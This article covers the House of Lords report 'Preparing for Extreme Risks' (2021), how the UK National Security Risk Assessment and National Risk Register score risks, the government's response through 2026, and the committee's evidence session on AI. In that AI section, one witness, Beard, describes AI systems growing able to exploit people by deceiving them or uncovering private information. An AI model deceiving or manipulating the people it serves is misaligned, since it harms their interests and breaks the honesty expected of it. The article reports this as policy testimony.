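# The House of Lords report "Preparing for Extreme Risks" (2021) and AI in UK risk planning

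## The inquiry and the risk assessment system it examined

On 3 December 2021 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a report on how the British government identifies and prepares for the worst things that could happen to the country. The report deals mainly with the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the most serious threats and hazards facing the UK, and its public version, the National Risk Register (NRR). The committee also took evidence on particular dangers, including artificial intelligence, which no heading in the NRR named at the time.

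### The committee and its evidence

The astronomer Lord Rees of Ludlow proposed the inquiry in 2020 to the Liaison Committee, which recommends subjects for the Lords' special inquiries. According to the House of Lords transcript, Rees argued that rare but enormous disasters, such as the breakdown of the electricity grid or a large release of radiation, get too little attention compared with familiar dangers like road accidents. He multiplied the probability of such events by their cost, as an insurer would, and arrived at a premium of billions or tens of billions. Current spending, he said, was "peanuts in comparison". He cited Covid-19 as a case where the country was underprepared, since the 2017 register had put the deaths from a new virus at no more than 100. Earl Howe, who was questioning him, suggested that the inquiry leave the handling of the pandemic to the many others looking into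 it, and Rees agreed.

The Liaison Committee took up his subject and one other, a national plan for sport and recreation (Parallel Parliament, 2020, debate of 29 July). On 15 October 2020 the House appointed the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning to consider both activities "in the context of disruptive national hazards". The notice of appointment, UK Parliament's *Lords Committee to consider hazardous risks to the United Kingdom* (2020), gave flooding, heatwaves and global pandemics as examples of these hazards. The committee had until the end of November 2021 to report.

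Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom chaired the committee. The other eleven members included Lord Rees, the former defence secretaries Lord Browne of Ladyton and Lord Robertson of Port Ellen, and the engineer Lord Mair. Three members (Rees, Browne and Lord Triesman) declared links with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that studies dangers that could destroy or cripple civilisation. The centre also gave evidence. David Alexander, professor of risk and disaster reduction at University College London, was the specialist adviser.

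The committee received 99 written submissions and questioned 85 witnesses in 29 sessions between 25 November 2020 and 23 June 2021. It began with central government, hearing first from Roger Hargreaves, director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the NSRA. It then examined case studies on AI, biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries, before hearing from insurers, businesses and soldiers. Later witnesses included charities, local emergency planners, officials from Singapore and Sweden, and three novelists. The committee finished by questioning ministers and officials, including Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser.

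The NSRA listed its risks at two levels of classification, Official-Sensitive and Secret, and the government also let the committee read the Official-Sensitive version in June 2021. Members used it to check their conclusions but did not discuss its contents in print. They also held two private conversations about possible changes to the NSRA with the ministers then responsible, Penny Mordaunt and her successor Michael Ellis.

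A select committee of this kind can question witnesses and recommend changes, but it cannot compel the government to make them. Ministers reply in writing, and in HM Government's *Government Response* they addressed each recommendation and stated which they accepted. The committee had already dissolved by then, on the day its report came out, according to the House of Lords' page *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee*.

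### Extreme risks, threats and hazards

The committee found no single accepted definition of an extreme risk, so it wrote its own, which describes extreme risks as high-impact events that would cause widespread damage to many aspects of society and "compromise the achievement of the strategic objectives set by the Government". These events may occur at global, national or regional level and could cause significant loss of life, loss of value or serious harm to society.

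The definitions the committee drew on cover both sudden shocks and chronic risks, which build up or persist over years. The committee's examples of chronic risks were growing resistance to antimicrobial drugs and the slow effects of climate change, such as the collapse of ice sheets.

The committee took its distinction between threats and hazards from the first public register, from 2008. That register defines a hazard as a natural event without malicious intent, and a threat as having malicious intent behind it. Taken literally, these definitions leave out industrial accidents, which are neither natural nor malicious. The 2019 NSRA avoided this problem by classifying risks as malicious or non-malicious, depending on whether a person or group intends to cause them.

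### How a risk passed through the assessment

The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019), the edition in force during the inquiry, describes the two older documents it merged: a National Risk Assessment, which covered domestic emergencies over five years, and a separate NSRA, which covered wider security risks, including international ones, over twenty. The merged assessment appeared every two years and allowed officials for the first time to compare a terrorist attack directly with a flood. The UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 has since released parts of it, so readers can now follow a single entry through the system. The entry for an influenza-type pandemic, which belonged to the Department of Health and Social Care, is a good example.

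The process began with horizon scanning, a systematic examination of information to identify possible threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the current parliamentary term. Each department scanned its own policy area, so the environment department looked for environmental risks and the health department looked for diseases. The committee took its terms from a Government Office for Science guide, which uses "futures" for ways of thinking about what may come and "foresight" for the tools for doing so. These tools include horizon scanning and scenarios, which are descriptions of what the future might be like.

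According to the official account of the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk then qualified only if there was a credible possibility of it occurring within two years. For most risks, that meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, it meant credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry one out, and that the UK was vulnerable. The event also had to amount to a civil emergency in law or a serious threat to national security, and to do considerable harm. A department proposing a new risk sent its reasons and sources to a cross-government steering group under the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. The group considered, among other things, whether the consequences differed from those of risks already on the list. Proposals that did not qualify went onto a list of "risks under review". A risk could go on this list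 because there was too little evidence to assess it.

For each risk that qualified, the department wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario for planners to use, which lies somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Choosing the scenario takes judgement, and the committee stressed that it is a planning tool, not a prediction. The scenarios are meant to make comparison fair, so that the best case of one risk isn't compared with the worst case of another. For a chronic risk, which has no single moment of impact, the department described an increase or decrease over a stated period.

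The health department modelled its influenza scenario on the 1918 pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population would fall ill, and up to a fifth of people would be off work in the peak weeks. The planning figures were 32.8 million casualties and 820,000 deaths, or one death for every forty people affected. According to the entry, a far more serious pandemic was possible, but milder ones were more likely.

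Departments consulted their own chief scientific advisers, the intelligence agencies, industry and outside academics while drafting scenarios. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat examined and challenged the drafts. For the most cross-cutting risks, it convened ten expert review groups on subjects from cyber security to behavioural science. Departments then filled in a spreadsheet on the likelihood and effects of each scenario that passed this review.

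#### The scores

According to the committee, the system scored each scenario's likelihood and impact on scales from 1 to 5. Each extra point meant that the scenario was ten times as likely or ten times as damaging. The assessment covered the next two years.

HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) gives a somewhat different account. It uses the two-year period only to decide whether a risk belongs on the list. The likelihood score is for the next year, and each step up the scale is about a fivefold increase. Over four steps, likelihood rises 625 times on a fivefold scale, compared with 10,000 times on a tenfold one. The committee cited private correspondence with the Cabinet Office for its account of likelihood, whereas officials printed the fivefold rule as the guide to reading the register's own matrix. The fivefold rule is therefore the safer one, at least for the published positions.

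Departments estimated the likelihood of accidents and natural events from historical data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they assessed the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then combined the three into one percentage on the same scale.

Impact had seven dimensions:

- human welfare, including deaths, casualties and evacuation
- behavioural impacts, such as public outrage
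- essential services, from transport and energy to health care
- economic damage
- environmental damage
- security, including policing and criminal justice
- international relations

Each dimension received a score from 0 to 5, and the Secretariat combined the scores into one overall figure. The register describes roughly what the levels meant, but warns that these descriptions are indications, not criteria that a risk must meet.

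| Overall impact | Economic cost | Deaths in the UK | People evacuated over three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (catastrophic) | more than £10 billion | more than 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 (significant) | £1 billion to £10 billion | about 201 to 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 (moderate) | £100 million to £1 billion | about 41 to 200 | 5,000 |
| 2 (minor) | £10 million to £100 million | about 9 to 40 | 200 to 1,000 |
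| 1 (limited) | less than £10 million | about 1 to 8 | 50 |

The money bands rise tenfold, as the committee wrote, but the bands for deaths rise about fivefold. The top band has no ceiling.

Pandemic influenza received an overall impact of 5. That figure was based on scores for individual indicators, each worth up to five points, and most dimensions had several indicators. The maximum was 245 points, which implies 49 indicators, 25 of them for essential services. Influenza scored 113: 56 out of 125 for essential services, 20 out of 45 for human welfare, 19 out of 25 for security, 9 out of 10 for behaviour, 4 out of 30 for international order, the full 5 for the economy and 0 for the environment. The separate entry for an emerging infectious disease, such as a new coronavirus, scored 40 points and received an overall impact of 3.

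The two scores placed the scenario on a matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Risks in the red area were likely to need their own plans, while planners could often rely on general arrangements for those in other colours. Each entry also had notes on uncertainty, the capabilities needed for a response and the time recovery might take. Because the scores covered only single events, the assessment listed related risks in words. "Linked" risks share a cause or trigger one another, as when storms cause floods. "Compound" risks have no common cause but make each other worse, as when heavy snow coincides with a fuel shortage.

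#### Sign-off and planning

Completed assessments went up through the departmental chief scientific advisers to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the deputy national security advisers, and committees of officials and ministers. Once these had signed off, each risk had a Lead Government Department, the ministry responsible for assessing and planning for it. The department's secretary of state had to ensure there were plans to prevent the risk, lessen it or respond to it. Other departments and the Cabinet Office provided support. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat had what Hargreaves called a "refereeing role". It could press departments to take part but had no power to formally audit their preparations.

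For influenza, the list of required capabilities included disease surveillance, rapid scientific advice, stockpiles of medical countermeasures, advance purchase agreements, and plans for handling a large number of deaths. Much of this would be useful in other emergencies too. Officials therefore grouped the consequences common to many risks into National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which state the greatest scale of each consequence that planners should expect. For example, severe cold might cause up to 3,000 excess deaths, a heatwave up to 2,000 and poor air quality up to 1,500, but the planning assumption was 820,000, the figure for influenza, because it was the largest.

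Local Resilience Forums are partnerships of the emergency services, councils, the health service and other public bodies. They received paper copies of the Official-Sensitive NSRA and used them to write risk assessments and plans for their own areas. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 set out the duties of the forums' members.

### The public register

After each NSRA, the government produced a new edition of the NRR for the public, businesses and charities. It published the 2020 edition on 18 December, three weeks after the committee's first hearing. It did so "with relatively little fanfare", according to *National Risk Register* (2021), an article from RUSI, a London defence institute.

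The 2019 NSRA contained about 130 risks, while the matrix in the 2020 register showed 38 groups of risks. Officials had grouped risks that called for similar preparations, under headings such as "attacks on transport" or "major fires", and plotted each group at the average position of its members. HM Government explained that this made the register easier to use and protected sensitive assessments. Readers could therefore see roughly how a type of risk was rated, but not the score of any single scenario within the group.

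Besides the matrix, the register included summaries of what the government was doing about each kind of risk and advice on what households could do for themselves. It also had a section on long-term trends such as climate change, which officials did not score for likelihood or impact. Covid-19 had its own case study but did not appear on the matrix, because the register excluded risks that were already happening.

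## What the committee wanted changed, and what the government did

The committee was content for the Civil Contingencies Secretariat to keep producing the NSRA, but judged the assessment "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". It proposed a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment" instead, which would tie each risk to emergency plans, exercises and the capabilities needed to respond. The committee also listed nine changes to method and presentation (paragraph 225) and proposed an independent body to check how well prepared the country is (paragraph 79).

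### The reply of March 2022

Ministers replied on 17 March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), and agreed with "the spirit" of the report. Going by the wording of each reply, they accepted nine of the 30 recommendations outright, agreed with the "principle" of eighteen, and rejected one and part of another. They responded to a proposal to rename the Secretariat only by promising to tell Parliament the outcome of a crisis management review.

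Ministers rejected the committee's recommendation that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, be legally required to publish audited plans for keeping their services running. They replied that departments already worked closely with the operators and encouraged them to write such plans, and that publishing sensitive ones could create a security risk. They promised to keep the matter under review. The committee also wanted the government to be prepared to pay volunteers for days of work they missed while helping in an emergency. Ministers declined without giving a reason, and described their own plan for a reserve of current and former civil servants.

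The government's agreement in principle ranged from a firm change of method to a promise to consider one. The replies on the NSRA, the independent body and that body's audits all fell into this group. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records a minister telling the Lords in January 2023 that the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations "in whole or in part", which was true but not very informative. The changes officials made to later editions of the assessment and register are better evidence. The committee cannot take all the credit for those changes, because the Secretariat was already reviewing its method with help from the Royal Academy of Engineering.

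### The two-year horizon

Roger Hargreaves, the Secretariat's director, defended the two-year period as more accurate. He told the committee that officials could give a more nuanced account of a risk over a short period and were less sure which direction it would take over a longer one. Sir Patrick Vallance disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Both could be right, since a forecast can be fairly accurate for the next two years and still leave out most of what a country should prepare for.

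The committee thought the two-year period hid both risks so rare or slow that they hardly register within it and risks that change fast. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, used the term "velocity" for the speed at which a risk can go from unlikely to likely, and called the failure to recognise it "a significant blind spot".

The length of the assessment period can greatly affect how likely a risk appears, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one risk has a constant 0.1% chance of occurring each year, while a second starts at 0.1% but its yearly chance doubles every year. Over two years, the total chance is about 0.2% for the first and 0.3% for the second, so an official scoring them would see little difference. Over five years, the totals are about 0.5% and 3.1%. The second risk's five-year total is about ten times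 its two-year total, and on the scale as the committee described it, a tenfold rise adds a whole point.

The committee proposed a five-year assessment, with officials reassessing every risk annually and high-velocity risks more often. It also wanted a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, risks with unpredictable timing, and the most significant risks. Some witnesses wanted a "live" document under constant revision. Gideon Henderson, chief scientific adviser at the environment department, supported continuous assessment but warned that without a regular deadline nobody would be forced to act.

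The government adopted the five-year period for some risks. In March 2022 it promised to update its assessments continuously and to look "up to 5 years" ahead where appropriate, but not for most malicious risks, because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable beyond two years. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which accompanied the 2023 register, departments assessed non-malicious risks over five years and malicious ones over two. The same periods still applied in 2026. An attack whose likelihood doubled every year, like the second risk in the illustration, would therefore be scored over two years, and officials would have to account for the rise through later updates.

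The government did not introduce the 15-year assessment. Officials instead took chronic risks out of the main method and, in July 2025, published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis of medium- and long-term dangers. Each time they update the NSRA, departments must now show how these dangers affect sudden emergencies. This partly meets the committee's aim for chronic risks, but it does not provide the 15-year assessment the committee also wanted for rare but sudden disasters, such as a national power failure.

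### Likelihood and impact scores

The committee found that for many risks the estimate of likelihood was uncertain by a factor of ten or more. On its version of the scale, a factor of ten is a whole point, which is enough to move a risk to a different column of the matrix. The problem was worst for attacks, which have no useful past statistics. Vallance warned that departments calculated the likelihood of malicious and non-malicious risks so differently that the result could be "a potentially skewed planning and funding system". He advised decision-makers against judging how much attention a risk deserved directly from its position on the matrix. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, was more worried about how people used the scores. He said they could focus so much on likelihood that they set aside rare events too damaging to ignore.

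Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, objected to the impact score too. He understood it to be an average across different kinds of harm, which he did not find meaningful. The method can't have been only a plain average, because pandemic influenza scored 113 points over 49 indicators, an average of 2.3 out of 5, yet received an overall impact of 5. But his objection applies to any method that adds the scores together, because an event that does enormous harm of one kind and little of any other can score lower than one that does moderate harm of every kind. Beddington wanted officials to show the separate effects and how widely each might vary.

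The committee wanted a second matrix that would plot impact against vulnerability. Its witnesses suggested two versions. Kristen MacAskill, a Cambridge engineer, suggested comparing the possible impact of an event with the system's ability to respond. Jim Hall and his colleagues proposed looking for the points in infrastructure networks where a failure would cause the most disruption. Where planners can do little more than guess how likely an event is, the main advantage of both approaches is that they don't require an estimate. But vulnerability alone gives no reason to prepare for a probable event before a very unlikely one, and the committee kept the likelihood matrix as well.

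The committee also wanted officials to group risks by the kind of management they need, using a system devised by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. Renn rates each risk on nine indicators: its likelihood, the damage it would do, how uncertain those estimates are, how far the harm spreads, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how long it takes to appear, how unfair its effects are, and its potential to cause social disorder. He uses these ratings to sort risks into six classes with names from Greek mythology.

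| Class | Likelihood and damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | low likelihood, high damage | nuclear power, large chemical plants |
| Cyclops | high damage, very uncertain likelihood | floods, earthquakes |
| Pythia | both highly uncertain | human interference in ecosystems |
| Pandora's box | both uncertain; damage lasting, widespread and irreversible | organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | both high and fairly well known, but damage comes late and causes little concern | climate change |
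| Medusa | both low, but public and expert opinion differ widely | mobile phones and electromagnetic fields |

Renn's system separates earthquakes from climate change, though an official who groups risks by subject might class both as natural hazards. It separates them because earthquakes call for preparation under uncertainty, while climate change calls for persuading people to act before they feel the damage. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of the system. The committee conceded that the names of the categories might need to change.

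In March 2022 the government promised to consider a stronger focus on vulnerability, to explain more clearly how the existing method accounted for it, and to give Renn's classes "due consideration". Neither the stronger focus nor Renn's classes appear in the method described in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials still plot likelihood against impact, and they divide risks into two categories, acute and chronic.

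Officials have changed the impact score, however. According to the guide, the overall figure now depends mainly on the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions, so a disaster no longer needs to be bad in every way to rank as catastrophic. This change addresses Beddington's complaint about averages. In the 2026 edition, for example, officials raised the loss of drinking water to the top impact score after further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services. The uncertainty about likelihood remains, and the likelihood bands (under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%) are narrower than the tenfold error the committee described.

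### Single scenarios and cascading failures

Three current and former Government Chief Scientific Advisers (Beddington, Vallance and Sir Mark Walport) told the committee that a single scenario might not represent a risk adequately. Beddington spoke of "enormous variation" between the most probable case, the reasonable worst case and the very worst.

Covid-19 was the committee's main example. According to the 2017 register, an emerging infectious disease, such as a new coronavirus, might make several thousand people ill and cause "up to 100 fatalities". By 18 November 2021 the UK had recorded Covid-19 as the cause of 166,730 deaths, more than 1,600 times as many. The government was less complacent about pandemics in general than this comparison suggests. The same register gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths for pandemic influenza, and the Covid-19 figure falls well inside it. In 2016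 health officials had also rehearsed a large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and identified problems with quarantine and protective equipment.

Officials had no scenario in which a disease other than influenza spread as widely as influenza. Each of the two entries assumed a particular scale, and the one that fitted the virus assumed too small an outbreak. Hargreaves recalled "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would mean influenza. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, called this "monomaniacal attention on pandemic flu". Several scenarios for an emerging disease might have exposed the gap, if someone had been willing to write a severe one. Millett said that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea of a disease killing millions.

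The committee's second complaint was that the NSRA dealt with events one at a time. Hall described tests of the electricity system in which 40% of the failures led to failures in other infrastructure. He also found that 15% of British homes were at risk of flooding, while 60% depended on infrastructure at risk of flooding. Ian Lisk, who chaired the Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies that reviews parts of the assessment, warned that no country had worked out how to model such chains of failures.

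The committee therefore asked for several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and for some cascading scenarios based on models of connected infrastructure. But more scenarios would lengthen the NSRA, and the committee also complained that it was too long to be useful and grew with every edition. Departments also had a reason to limit the number of scenarios. Their guidance, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, was to write generic ones and avoid several with very similar consequences. To reconcile more scenarios with a shorter document, the committee proposed organising the NSRA around consequences that many emergencies share, with a short list of exceptional risks that need special plans.

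The government agreed to include more than one scenario where this would reduce uncertainty and where the impacts and the response would differ. The committee wanted modelled scenarios of cascading risks, but the government offered only exercises with emergency planners after the next NSRA. It thought its planning assumptions already dealt with common consequences.

The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, with separate entries for flooding from rivers, the sea and surface water. The guide describes how a national power failure could cause water, communications and transport to fail in turn. Officials revised the entry on power failure after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Yet each assessment is still based on the reasonable worst-case scenario, even though the Covid inquiry, in its first report in July 2024, also urged governments to stop relying on single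 scenarios of this kind.

The pandemic entry has changed more. Officials used to base it on influenza, but it now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the July 2025 plan. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen. Officials give it a 5–25% chance of happening within five years and the highest impact score.

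### Secrecy

Officials and people they had chosen did most of the checking of the NSRA. The committee could not easily find out who sat on the expert groups that reviewed it. Even some official reviewers saw only part of the document because, Lisk said, some agencies in his partnership lacked the clearance to read the more classified material. Hargreaves accepted the criticism and said that independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round".

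The head of a logistics body outside government told the committee he had never heard of the risk register. David Blagden, a security lecturer at Exeter, saw good reasons for secrecy about attacks but few for secrecy about floods or diseases, where publication would let outsiders test the assumptions. The committee read the Official-Sensitive NSRA and concluded that much of it could safely be public. It could not quote any of that content, so readers cannot check this judgement.

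The committee proposed a presumption of publication, under which the government would release the whole Official-Sensitive text except where this posed a direct risk to national security. Ministers agreed to share as much as possible, but described a narrower rule that information should go to everyone who needed it "for awareness or action". This would still let officials decide who needed to know, whereas the committee's rule would require them to justify keeping something secret.

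The government ended up closer to the committee's rule than its reply had suggested. The Cabinet Office (2023) took what it called a "transparent by default" approach to the 2023 register and released more information than ever before. For the first time, the register followed the structure and content of the NSRA and used the same method. The 2020 edition had shown only group averages, whereas the 2023 edition assessed 89 individual risks, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Readers can now see and challenge the score for a particular scenario.

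The NSRA itself is still classified. Officials also withhold some entries for commercial reasons, an exception the committee had not proposed. The 2026 edition leaves out some highly sensitive subjects.

Publishing the register doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. Penny Mordaunt, then the responsible minister, told the committee that nobody expected the public to "rummage through GOV.UK" for it. The committee wanted a brochure every two years, modelled on one that Sweden had published for its citizens. The government agreed with the aim of raising public awareness but did not agree to the brochure. It has since created a website with advice for households, and in July 2026 it was planning a national campaign for later that year.

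### Independent audit

The Secretariat had no power to audit departments, so it relied on persuasion, which Hargreaves described as "carrot rather than stick". Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, said that the education department had lacked a specific pandemic policy, although the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks since 2010. Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, had found the country's plans insufficient for a severe one, but departments had still not acted on its central lessons when Covid-19 arrived. The government had identified both the danger and the weakness in its plans, but nobody had the power to insist on a remedy.

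Witnesses attributed the neglect to the incentives ministers face. Preparation costs money now and will probably bring no visible reward, because any one disaster is unlikely to happen during a government's term. The committee cited research that put the average benefit of reducing disaster risk at about four times its cost, but the benefit may go to a later government. Some witnesses suggested a minister for resilience. Letwin replied that such a minister would lack money and the rank to challenge the Chancellor and the Prime Minister, and the committee agreed.

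The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the departments, under a new Government Chief Risk Officer. The Office would set standards, audit departments against them and publish independent analysis, with a standing council of experts to challenge it. It would also keep a digital library of lessons from exercises and emergencies. Its audits would go every year to Parliament, where a new joint committee of both Houses would examine them. The Secretariat would continue to write the NSRA, so that the Office would not be auditing its own work.

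The government objected that a new body might weaken the accountability of the people who manage each risk. It postponed a decision until after the review of crisis management and the Covid inquiry, but it accepted a yearly parliamentary debate on the NSRA. By January 2023 it had decided against the new body.

The UK Government had by then set out the alternative in its Resilience Framework of December 2022, announcing a Head of Resilience to guide good practice and encourage departments to follow standards, a training academy, and an annual statement to Parliament. The Cabinet Office had already split its resilience work into long-term preparation and crisis response in September 2022. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, praised much of the framework. It welcomed the promise of a clear owner for every risk, but thought this would be a major improvement only if the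 government did it thoroughly and with outside experts.

Ministers gave the first annual statement on 4 December 2023 (UK Government, 2023), and Defence Online (2026) reported another in July 2026. The statement gives Parliament a regular opportunity to ask questions, but in it the government reports on its own performance, which the committee had wanted someone else to do.

The Covid inquiry raised the matter again in its first report, which called for an independent statutory body for preparedness and resilience. It also recommended that the Cabinet Office, instead of a single lead department, take charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of government. In 2025 a COBR Directorate, named after the government's crisis committee, reunited long-term preparation with crisis response. By July 2026 ministers had also strengthened the Cabinet Office's role in whole-of-government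 emergencies and held the country's largest pandemic exercise. Lead departments were still responsible for individual risks.

Two of the newer arrangements resemble the committee's proposals more in name than in function. Five Chief Resilience Officers now work in a trial programme for Local Resilience Forums, but they have no authority over Whitehall departments. Independent chairs now lead the expert panels that review the NSRA, which addresses the complaint about outside challenge. The panels test whether a department has described a risk correctly, but the Office the committee proposed would also have tested whether the department was ready for it.

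## What the inquiry heard and said about AI

On 13 January 2021 the committee held a session on the risks of technology with four witnesses: Stephen Cave, who ran Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER); Caroline Gorski, head of the data laboratories at the engine maker Rolls-Royce; and John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*. The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) records a discussion that ranged from cyberattacks to Brexit but kept returning to AI.

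### The dangers the witnesses described

Cave thought it was a mistake to treat AI as one more risk to plot on a chart beside flooding. He compared AI to steam power. He said a committee considering the steam engine 200 years ago might have worried about exploding boilers and missed industrialised warfare, rapid urbanisation and the rise of communism and fascism. He thought the NSRA left out most of what AI would do by covering two specific uses of digital technology, cyberattacks and disinformation. It also mixed causes, such as cyberattacks, with outcomes, such as civil unrest.

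Cave wanted officials to start from a short list of outcomes to avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or the failure of the democratic process, and ask how AI might make each more likely. A week before he spoke, a crowd had stormed the US Capitol, and he blamed online disinformation for fuelling the movement behind it. He asked the committee to imagine the same movement after driverless lorries had put a few million truck drivers out of work. An official who assessed unemployment and disinformation separately would miss how one could worsen the other.

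A drawback of Cave's approach is that a danger spread across many entries may have no department in charge of it. He agreed that assigning each risk to a department was crucial for accountability, but thought the Cabinet Office could coordinate the rest with its existing powers. That was optimistic, since the Civil Contingencies Secretariat could not audit departments.

The other witnesses described more specific dangers. Thornhill had experimented with OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 and expected such systems to multiply disinformation. He also imagined swarms of drones with facial recognition attacking cities. When Lord Rees asked whether AI would make cyberattacks worse, Beard replied that attackers and defenders were both already using it. Beard was most concerned about AI's growing ability to exploit people by deceiving them or finding out things they thought were private.

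Gorski treated an AI system's fairness to people, its trustworthiness and its safety as separate questions. By "trustworthy" she meant that it behaves as its developers expect throughout its life. A system that continues to learn can drift from that behaviour, so developers have to monitor it. But a system can also do appalling things exactly as programmed, so she wanted safety discussed separately, covering psychological, political and economic harm as well as physical injury. Rolls-Royce had published its own checks for industrial AI, the Aletheia Framework, in December 2020, having developed them for robots that inspect engine parts.

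None of the four described an AI system escaping human control, though Gorski's account of drift came closest. Thornhill mentioned existential risk only to say that experts disagreed about it, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at opposite ends of the range. No one gave a date or a probability for a catastrophe. Beard compared the state of knowledge about AI to that of quantum mechanics in 1930, when even physicists did not fully understand it.

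The witnesses treated disinformation and cyberattacks as present dangers and expected other effects to build up over many years. Beard said that technological risks needed immediate action even though they would not reach their full extent for years. He said the Ministry of Defence, for example, assessed the risks of new technologies when it bought them, but only under current conditions. It did not consider how they would interact with whatever else was in use 10, 20 or 30 years later.

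### What they asked the government to do

At the end of the session Lord Mair asked each witness for one recommendation. Cave repeated that the risk assessment should separate outcomes from causes. Gorski, who had earlier urged the government to involve safety-critical industries, wanted more voices in the debate about AI. Thornhill proposed national resilience exercises like Sweden's, but with teachers, farmers and other ordinary citizens taking part. Beard wanted engineers to regard safety as an inherent part of building AI, and said his father had never felt the need to call the bridges he built "non-collapsing".

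Only Cave answered by proposing a change to the NSRA itself. During the session the witnesses had also suggested teaching digital literacy at every stage of education, preparing workers for economic disruption and agreeing international standards for responsible AI. Thornhill mentioned an American debate about an agency that would approve algorithms for sensitive uses, such as health care and criminal sentencing, before anyone could deploy them.

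In CSER's submission, *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues urged Britain to take an early lead in seeking international bans and arms control agreements on military uses of AI, especially where these might affect nuclear forces. They wanted investment in regulation, auditing and academic research so that outsiders could hold developers to account. They also saw a "window of opportunity" to set international norms for AI before governments settled into other arrangements.

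Avin and colleagues proposed a way of analysing extreme risks that does not depend on past cases. An analyst identifies the critical system that a threat could damage, how the damage could spread across the world, and why people might fail to prevent or contain it. Cave's worry about automation in the energy grid can illustrate the method. The critical system would be the electricity supply, the damage might spread through software that many operators share, and engineers might fail to spot the fault in time because the software is too opaque. This kind of analysis can help planners decide where to put safeguards, though it does not produce a probability.

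Hilton, another CSER affiliate, made the strongest criticism of the NSRA's treatment of new technologies in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*. Drawing on interviews with twelve civil servants, he argued that the two-year period excluded dangers that were unlikely now but would grow. Disinformation had been a trend for years, he wrote, yet it entered the public register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G masts and other infrastructure. He also objected to the 1 in 100,000 entry threshold, because any estimate of likelihood for a new kind of danger is highly speculative and officials could exclude a serious risk based on a guess.

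Three committee members declared links with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Among them, Lord Browne was a visiting researcher there and Lord Rees was, according to the centre, its founder. Rees also co-wrote the 2018 paper that set out the three-part analysis in CSER's submission, and Hilton had worked for him on the campaign to set up the committee. Some of the case for attention to extreme risks therefore came from people who had worked closely with a member, though this does not make the evidence wrong. The links also make it unlikely that AI received little space because its advocates could not get a hearing.

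### How little reached the report

The committee mentioned AI only twice in the first four chapters of the House of Lords report. Paragraph 8 lists AI among the case studies on which members heard evidence. In paragraph 102, the committee wrote that Cave, Beard, Gorski and Thornhill all highlighted the value of international efforts to tackle the risks of AI.

That sentence simplifies what the witnesses said. Lord Robertson asked how far Britain could reduce risks of all kinds on its own, and only Cave mentioned AI in his reply. He welcomed international standards but said that Britain could do "the bulk of what needs to be done" at home. Thornhill thought cooperation was desirable but said his readers regularly told him multilateralism was dead. Gorski had argued for international action on AI in answer to an earlier question. The footnote credits the evidence to the biosecurity specialist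 Piers Millett, who did not appear at the session.

None of the recommendations in those four chapters concerns AI, and the nine changes that the committee proposed to the NSRA were general. The committee made more use of other parts of the January evidence. It cited Thornhill when it praised Sweden's system of "total defence", which involves the whole of society in preparing for emergencies, and it cited Beard on the need for varied viewpoints. Its proposal to organise the NSRA around consequences that many emergencies share resembles Cave's list of outcomes, although Cave wanted to trace what might cause them and the committee mainly wanted a shorter document and better planning.

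Biological risk received much fuller treatment than AI. The committee included a box on "bioterror" and "bio-error", meaning deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents. Its examples were the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, and a leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory that infected fishermen on the Aral Sea with smallpox in 1971. The box also covers dual-use research, which has beneficial purposes but could help someone cause harm. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, told the committee that nobody oversaw such research.

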